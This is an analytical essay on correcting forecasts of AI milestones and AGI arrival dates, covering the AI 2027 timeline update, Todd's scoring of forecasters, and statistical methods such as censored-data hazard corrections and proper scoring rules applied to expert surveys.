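In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimate to calculate new dates. METR had guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Taking 80% of a doubling gives a speed-up factor of 1.7 if the causes multiply or 1.8 if they add, and the update uses 1.7. The same calculation on METR's full range would give factors from about 1.2 to 2.5.

On this measure, Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose distribution was the fastest in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. The group now forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. A superhuman AI researcher is roughly an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months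 earlier, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030.

Simple extrapolations in the update put the arrival of the AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The group also took its existing model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. The median arrival date in those futures was February 2027. Few of the model's futures met that condition, so this date depends on outcomes the group had thought very unlikely. The dates were later when the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026.

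METR's report was the largest single influence on the new forecasts, but not the only one. The group described its explanation for the model's failure as preliminary. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks people should have expected METR's findings. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

These forecasts will be hard to score because they assume no slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for AI companies to slow down, and several of them have expressed support. If the companies do slow down and no superhuman AI researcher appears by the end of 2027, the forecast will not have failed, because its assumption did not hold. Counting the late arrival as an error would make the group look too optimistic about the pace of AI.

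### Why one steady pace fails

The 65% compares reality with a scenario that already includes acceleration. By the end of 2026, AI in that scenario is making software research 1.9 times as fast. METR's factor of two compares Anthropic with its own past, so it would be a mistake to multiply the two figures and conclude that progress now runs at 130% of the scenario's pace.

A correction can also move a forecast in the wrong direction if the pace of progress later changes. Suppose someone in April 2025 forecast a milestone ten years away, and progress then ran at 75% of the expected pace for 16 months, producing one year's worth of expected progress. A correction made in August 2026 that assumed a constant 75% pace would lengthen the forecast to 13.3 years in total. But if the pace then rises to 1.5 times the expected pace and stays there, the remaining nine years' worth takes six years, and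 the milestone arrives 7.3 years after the original forecast.

The change matters less for the scenario's own dates because they are so close. In August 2026, about nine months of the scenario remained before coding automation, assuming progress at 75% of the scenario's pace. Doubling the pace to 150% from then on would bring the date forward from August 2027 to February 2027.

### Todd's comparison of forecasters

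Todd's comparison, published in October 2026, puts forecasts from several groups side by side over 18 months. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts did better but were still too slow, and that AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Besides the cases already described, he scored these forecasts:

| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome according to Todd |
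|---|---|---|
| Todd: FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 40% by the end of 2025 |
| Todd: LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Todd: METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 6 hours | apparently on track |
| Most forecasters: share of work tasks assisted by AI, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| Superforecasters: combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
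| *AI 2027*: annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |
| Todd: revenue of the leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | possibly too high |

Other sources support most of these figures. Epoch AI also reports a FrontierMath score of about 40% at the end of 2025. The $38 billion is consistent with the AI Futures Project's account of its scenario, in which the leading company's revenue grows from $18 billion in 2025 to $55 billion in 2026. The LiveCodeBench figure of 53% is less certain, because the Forecasting Research Institute reports 33% for GPT-5.2 on the test's hard problems. Todd may be using a different set of problems, but his forecast of 23% was too low by either figure.

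*AI 2027* forecast progress that was too fast on most measures but much too slow on revenue, so stretching its whole timeline by a factor of 1.33 would make its revenue forecast worse.

Todd blames his errors partly on not knowing whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he forecast progress halfway between the old and new trends. He also did not appreciate that, on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as large as one from 10% to 20%. Other forecasters may have made the same mistakes, so the errors in the table may not be independent.

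### What company leaders said

Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. That fits either an error ratio between 1 and 3 or a delay of up to 12 months, and it is impossible to tell from forecasts made six months ahead which is right. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in April 2025 that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Multiplying the five years by up to three would put the end of that period between 2030 and 2040, while adding up to a year would put it in 2030 or 2031.

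The leaders' longer forecasts also have no outcomes yet, and some are too vague to score. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to define Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" precisely enough to test. It gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but argues that this one is unlikely to come true and that Anthropic should have added intermediate predictions. OpenAI's date of March 2028 for an AI researcher is a goal rather than a forecast, so missing it may show only that the company aimed high.

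Todd's rule is best treated as an impression of a small and selective record. Leaders choose which predictions to make in public, and journalists are more likely to repeat the bold ones. Leaders seldom give probabilities, so nobody can calculate a PIT value or tell whether six months was a median or an early possibility. Access to unreleased models should make their short-range forecasts better than an outsider's, but their interest in selling products and shares may reduce their accuracy. A correction based on their predictions about next year's models may not suit their views on AGI.

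Not every prominent optimist expected progress too soon. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's recent progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed his forecast as fantasy.

### Corrections do not transfer between groups

Whether a forecast is too early or too late depends on who made it as well as on how fast AI progressed. Suppose a company leader expects AGI in five years, the expert panel's median is 24 years, and AGI arrives in ten. The error ratio, which is the actual time divided by the forecast time, is 2 for the leader and 0.42 for the panel, so correcting the forecasts would mean doubling the leader's and cutting the panel's by more than half.

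Applying one group's correction to another group's forecasts would therefore produce large errors. The factor of 1.33 from *AI 2027* would move the panel's median from 2050 to 2058, and the upper end of Todd's rule for company leaders would move it to 2098. The superforecasters' error ratio of 0.21 on the Mathematical Olympiad would shorten a company leader's five-year forecast to about one year.

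Choosing a group because of its forecasts creates a bias. If a hundred people make equally noisy guesses about the same date, the ten earliest guesses will usually be too early and the ten latest too late, even if the hundred are right on average. Kokotajlo's group and the company leaders attract attention partly because their dates are so early. Some of their apparent optimism may come from this selection effect, which would be smaller in a sample of forecasters chosen before anyone knew their answers.

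## Which correction matches the shape of the errors

Each correction fits a different pattern of past errors. If a fixed shift is right, forecasts should miss by about the same number of years whether the horizon was three years or fifty. If a constant factor is right, the error ratios should be similar at every horizon. A change of spread makes sense if too many or too few outcomes fall in the tails. A quantile map requires the distribution of PIT values to stay the same from one set of forecasts to the next.

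The table shows the errors of nine forecasts on all three scales. All the forecasts come from the 2016 researcher survey except the Olympiad forecast, which superforecasters made in 2022. A negative error means the milestone arrived earlier than forecast.

| Milestone | Forecast median | Actual wait | Error in years | Error ratio | PIT value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | 3 years | 3 years | 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
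| Angry Birds | 4 | over 7 | over +3 | over 1.7 | over 0.90 |
| Sorting long lists | 5 | 6 | +1 | 1.2 | 0.58 |
| Folding laundry | 5.5 | over 7 | over +1.5 | over 1.2 | over 0.63 |
| History essay | 7 | 7 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Simple Python code | 10 | 5 | −5 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| Open-ended questions | 10 | 6 | −4 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| Olympiad gold | 12.7 | 2.7 | −10 | 0.21 | about 0.02 |
| Publishable theorems (disputed) | 50 | 10 | −40 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

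The arrival years for the 2016 tasks, other than theorems, come from Alexander, who graded them in mid-2023. Their PIT values are based on linear interpolation between each task's 10%, 50% and 90% dates. Adamczewski stresses that turning a few stated points into a curve takes judgement, so the second decimal of these PIT values means little.

Neither a fixed shift nor a constant factor fits these errors. Six of the milestones with ten-year medians had arrived by 2023, all four or five years early, but moving every forecast earlier by that much would have put the poker date before the survey. Those six have error ratios of 0.5 or 0.6, while the five milestones with medians of seven years or less that had arrived by 2023 have ratios between 1.0 and 1.2.

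This comparison is biased against the ten-year forecasts, though. After seven years, the only ten-year forecasts with known arrival dates are those whose milestones came early, so their error ratios can't be above 0.7.

### Why early arrivals dominate a young record

Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 random events and a forecaster who knew the exact distribution of each event's date. Each forecast gave the probability that an event would happen by a deadline. Whenever Lehmann checked the resolved forecasts before the last deadline, the events had happened more often than forecast. The forecasts matched the observed frequency only at the end, because a question can resolve yes as soon as the event happens but can resolve no only once the deadline passes.

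The same bias appears in real forecasts. Among 2,018 resolved questions on Metaculus, 35 had deadlines after the day Lehmann collected the data. Including those 35 questions, 1.7% of the total, raised the share of events that happened by 1.47 percentage points relative to the forecasts.

AI forecasts extend much further ahead, so the bias can be far larger. Suppose many milestones follow the expert panel's fitted AGI curve exactly. The average error ratio would be 0.12 among milestones that arrive within five years, 0.24 among those that arrive within ten, and still only 0.80 among those that arrive within forty. For decades, a grader who looked only at milestones that had arrived would find a large error in a perfect forecast.

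Lehmann's remedy for yes-or-no questions is to score only those whose deadlines have passed. A forecast distribution over years already gives a probability of arrival by the grading date, so the grader can score that probability for every milestone, including those not yet reached.

### Four arrivals and four open milestones

An invented example with eight forecasts, graded after six years, shows how much the open milestones matter. Each forecast is a Weibull curve with the same shape as the panel's but its own median. The last column gives the total hazard, −ln(1 − F), up to the arrival or the grading date.

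| Forecast median | Status after six years | Total hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | arrived after 2 years | 0.26 |
| 6 | arrived after 3 | 0.26 |
| 8 | arrived after 5 | 0.35 |
| 10 | arrived after 4 | 0.19 |
| 6 | open | 0.69 |
| 10 | open | 0.33 |
| 15 | open | 0.19 |
| 20 | open | 0.12 |

If the grader drops the open milestones, the best hazard multiplier is 4 arrivals divided by a total hazard of 1.06, or 3.8. For curves of this shape, that equals a constant factor of 0.39, which would cut the panel's AGI median from 24 years to 9.5.

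To include the open milestones, the grader uses the survival function, S(t) = 1 − F(t), which is the probability that a milestone is still open after t years. An arrival contributes the density f at its date, and an open milestone contributes S at the grading date. *Countdown Regression* (2018) trains medical forecasts with the same rule. Multiplying all eight contributions and taking the logarithm gives, apart from a constant,

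4 × ln k − 2.39 × k

where 2.39 is the total hazard of all eight milestones. This is highest when k = 4/2.39, or 1.67. The constant factor is then 0.70 and the AGI median becomes 16.8 years.

The survival function also shows what was wrong with the first answer. The chance that all four open milestones would still be open is 26% under the original forecasts, 11% with k at 1.67, and 0.6% with k at 3.8. Even the better estimate is very uncertain, with an approximate 95% interval of 8 to 33 years for the AGI median. Four arrivals are too few to rule out that the forecasts needed no correction, or needed to move later.

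This method assumes that the grading date is unrelated to when the milestones arrive. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) makes the equivalent assumption for patients, that the end of follow-up carries no extra information about when a patient would have had the event. The assumption may not hold for AI records, because people are more likely to check old forecasts after a surprise. Both gradings of the 2016 survey appeared within about seven months of ChatGPT's release.

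### Distance and subject in the 2016 survey

The same calculation works for all 32 tasks in the 2016 survey, using Alexander's grades and the three dates Levermore lists for each task. An open task can have a total hazard above 1 if the forecasters were confident it would be finished by now, as with Angry Birds, which contributes 2.3.

| Forecast median | Tasks | Arrived by mid-2023 | Total hazard | Estimate of k |
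|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 7 years | 11 | 5 | 11.1 | 0.45 |
| 8 to 10 years | 17 | 6 | 4.9 | 1.2 |
| 20 to 50 years | 4 | 0 | 0.3 | too few to say |
| All | 32 | 11 | 16.3 | 0.68 |

With the open tasks included, the ten-year forecasts no longer look much too late. The near milestones arrived at less than half the forecast rate. If AI had met both mathematics milestones by mid-2026 and the other two distant milestones were still open, k for the last group would be about 5. Near milestones would then be arriving later than forecast and distant ones earlier.

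But much of this pattern may come from the subjects of the tasks. Most of the overdue near milestones are games or physical tasks, and the two distant ones that may have arrived are both in mathematics. Grouping the tasks by subject produces a much larger gap:

| Subject | Tasks | Arrived by mid-2023 | Total hazard | Estimate of k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and code | 6 | 6 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Games and robots | 10 | 1 | 7.8 | 0.13 |
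| Everything else | 16 | 4 | 6.0 | 0.67 |

Distance may still matter within a subject. For text and code, k is 1.3 for the two near tasks and 4.4 for the four ten-year ones. But three of those four arrived in 2022, so this is close to a single observation. Games and robots show no such trend, since none of their five more distant tasks had arrived.

A single number fails here because it averages errors in opposite directions. The overall k of 0.68 would make every forecast later, including the text and code forecasts that were already too late.

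The groups are small, and a common way to cope with that is to pull each estimate towards no correction:

k = (arrivals + c) / (total hazard + c)

Here c is the number of correctly forecast arrivals the grader adds to each group as a precaution. With c at 4, the estimates become 1.5 for text and code, 0.42 for games and robots, and 0.80 for everything else. The groups stay in the same order, but none gets an extreme correction based on only a handful of tasks.

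It isn't obvious which subject's correction should apply to AGI. The laundry forecast is not very relevant to mainly non-physical work. But AGI arrives only when AI masters the last mainly non-physical occupation, so progress in writing and mathematics could be much faster than forecast without making AGI arrive much sooner.

A correction by distance would depend heavily on the theorems milestone. If five-year forecasts take six years and the fifty-year theorems forecast took ten, a straight line in log time through those two points gives b₁ of 0.22 and turns the panel's 24-year AGI forecast into 8.5 years. If the theorems milestone doesn't count as reached until 2036, b₁ becomes 0.52 and the corrected forecast is 13.6 years. The corrected AGI forecast therefore shifts by about five years depending on what counts as autonomous mathematics.

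### Unstable tails

Changing the spread wouldn't reconcile the surveys. In the 2016 survey, 28 tasks had a 10% date within seven years. If the forecasts were well calibrated, we would expect about three of those tasks to arrive by their 10% dates, but only one did, and it arrived exactly on that date. If anything, the forecasts gave too much probability to early arrival.

Six years later the same questions produced the opposite result. AI had already met three of the milestones. Of the other 29, at least five arrived before their 10% dates, and all five came within a year of the survey. That timing is remarkable. The count alone isn't, because if the milestones were independent, a forecaster with correct probabilities would eventually see five or more such arrivals about 16% of the time.

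A quantile map has the same problem. PIT values for arrivals range from 0.10 to 0.60 in the 2016 survey, but nearly all are below 0.10 in the 2022 survey. A map based on the 2016 survey would have been badly wrong for the 2022 one.

If we count only arrivals up to the summer of 2022, the 2016 forecasts give a k of about 0.3, because several near milestones were overdue. Correcting the 2022 survey with that k would have moved its dates later, which was the wrong direction, since ChatGPT met five of the milestones three months afterwards.

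### One surprise counted four times

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave probabilities of 2.3%, 7.2%, 9.3% and 20.1% to the four related AI outcomes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. A literal quantile map can use the three benchmark probabilities like PIT values if they are tail probabilities.

With only those four values, a quarter of outcomes arrive by the 2.3% date, half by the 7.2% date and all of them by the 20.1% date. Applying this correction to the panel's AGI forecast gives quartiles of 2.2, 5.1 and 6.1 years. The outer quartiles are less than four years apart, down from 26. The corrected forecast also treats AGI as certain within eleven years, because it assigns no probability to the latest 80% of the panel's distribution.

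The strength of this evidence depends on how closely the four outcomes are related. If the forecasts were right and the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four values being 20.1% or less would be 0.201⁴, or about 0.2%. If one common surprise fully determined all four, it would be 20%. The true chance is presumably in between, but all four outcomes reflect the same few years of progress in language models.

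A standard approximation for how many independent observations n related ones are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between any two errors. With ρ at 0.5, the four outcomes are worth 1.6 independent ones. Adding more from the same period helps little, since even a thousand would be worth only about two.

A single event can also cause errors in several forecasters' predictions. The mathematics results of 2026 surprised researchers and superforecasters. Even Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had given AI only a 7% chance of solving an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize Problems by December 2027.

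A shared error in pace should widen the forecast for a future milestone. Let s² be the variance of the log error ratio, and let ρ be the share of it that all milestones in one period have in common. Someone estimates the average error from n milestones in one period and uses it to correct a forecast for a new period with its own pace. The variance around the corrected forecast is

s² × (1 + ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

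The ρ in the middle is there because the past period may have been unusually fast or slow, and no number of milestones from that period can remove this uncertainty. With s at 0.8, which is close to the spread of the panel's forecast, the upper quartile divided by the lower quartile is:

| Past milestones | Independent errors | Half the variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| 30 | 3.0 | 3.8 |

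So the tournament justifies shifting the distribution somewhat earlier and widening it, whereas the literal map narrowed it. If the pace of the past period continues, the shared error carries over and a larger correction is right. But the pace may change again. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled. Such a change would affect many open milestones together, and the errors from earlier years reflect little or none of it. Mother Jones quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", though many of the premises behind such forecasts remain contested.

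Outcomes from another period would be more useful than extra benchmarks from this one. The next batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* also reports that researchers in the 2023 survey gave at least a 50% chance that AI would build a payment processing site from scratch by 2028.

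### Scoring the corrections

A fair comparison needs a proper score, meaning one whose expected value is best when forecasters report what they really believe. One is the log score, ln f(y), where y is the actual arrival date and higher is better. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures how far the whole cumulative curve was from the outcome:

CRPS = ∫₀^y F(t)² dt + ∫_y^∞ (1 − F(t))² dt

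The first part penalises probability on dates before the arrival, and the second penalises probability on dates after it. The result is in years, and lower is better. Multiplying the panel's remaining times by 2/3 has these effects:

| AGI arrives | Log score, original | Log score, corrected | CRPS, original | CRPS, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2031 | −3.9 | −3.4 | 12.6 years | 7.1 years |
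| May 2065 | −4.4 | −4.9 | 8.6 | 14.7 |

CRPS and the log score weight milestones differently. For the same proportional miss, a forecast with a two-year median has one-twelfth the CRPS of a forecast with a 24-year median, so an average CRPS mostly reflects the distant forecasts. The difference in log score between two corrections is the same whether time is measured in months or years. But the log score is minus infinity if a milestone arrives on a date that the forecast ruled out, and the literal quantile map ruled out AGI arriving after eleven years.

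Milestones still open at the grading date enter the log score through ln S at that date, as in the example of eight forecasts. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023) proves that an extension of the log score to censored data is strictly proper, meaning that the true distribution has a better expected score than any other forecast. The CRPS needs more care. *Countdown Regression* introduced a version for censored data and claimed it was proper, but Jonkers and colleagues point to later work showing that it need not be.

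With a fixed grading date, that version penalises a forecast for any probability after that date if the milestone has arrived, but ignores everything after that date if the milestone is still open. This flaw lets a forecaster improve the score by claiming that every milestone not reached by the grading date would arrive the next day. Jonkers and colleagues' version for a fixed cut-off removes this incentive by stopping both calculations at the grading date.

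For the 2016 survey, the change in log score from a hazard multiplier can be calculated directly from the arrivals and total hazards. A correction with more numbers always fits past data at least as well, so the last column subtracts 1 for each fitted number, a standard adjustment called Akaike's criterion.

| Correction to the 2016 forecasts | Numbers fitted | Change in total log score | After adjustment |
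|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1.79, as for the 16-year AGI median | 0 | −6.4 | −6.4 |
| One best value of k (0.68) | 1 | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| Separate k for three distances | 3 | +2.5 | −0.5 |
| Separate k for three subjects | 3 | +6.9 | +3.9 |

Only the correction by subject beats leaving the forecasts unchanged. Its advantage is probably exaggerated, because the subject groups are based on patterns people noticed after the outcomes were known, and the adjustment treats the text and code arrivals as independent. A stricter test would fix the groups in advance, estimate each correction from one survey and score it on the next.

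Levermore's Brier scores appear to be the only published test of any of these corrections on AI arrival dates. They cover only the constant factor, so no published work seems to compare that correction with a fixed shift, a change of spread or a quantile map.

### The case for leaving forecasts uncorrected

Forecasters may already have corrected for their past errors. Suppose a panel had an AGI median of 36 years, noticed that milestones kept arriving earlier than its short-range forecasts, and cut the median to 24. Multiplying the new median by 2/3 because of those same early arrivals would give 16 years and count the evidence twice. Todd says that he had fixed two of his main mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

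Some recent groups had little bias to correct, at least on test scores. Epoch AI describes a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. They forecast a 2025 score of 1.1 on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, and the result was 1.13. On SWE-bench Verified they forecast 88% and the result was 80.9%. A more optimistic forecast would have been worse on SWE-bench and could have been only slightly better on RE-Bench. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of public predictions, also finds that most predictions about 2025 overestimated AI, although people who make notable short-range predictions tend to expect fast progress.

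In Epoch's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as people who expected them later, so accuracy on those questions didn't show who was right about distant dates. Errors in forecasting next year's benchmark results may therefore be of little use for estimating errors in forecasting AGI.

A forecast can also be out of date without being biased. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) notes that the answers in the latest researcher survey were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them. Anyone using the survey's 2042 median in late 2026 should account for what has happened since researchers answered, but a bias correction would be the wrong way to do it.

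But forecasters' adjustments have often been incomplete. By the spring of 2026 the expert panel had years of early arrivals to learn from, yet the Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR published a time horizon close to the panel's end-of-year median less than three weeks after the survey opened. Respondents to Epoch's survey, despite their good forecasts on other questions, expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion.

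Leaving a forecast alone means choosing k = 1. A partial correction is often easier to defend than a full correction or none. In the invented example, the AGI median was 9.5 years without the open milestones and 16.8 with them. Adding four correctly forecast arrivals as a precaution moves the 16.8 to 20.5. If half the variance in the errors was shared, the four real arrivals count as only about 1.6 independent ones, and scaling down their evidence to match gives 22 years, two years earlier than the panel's median.
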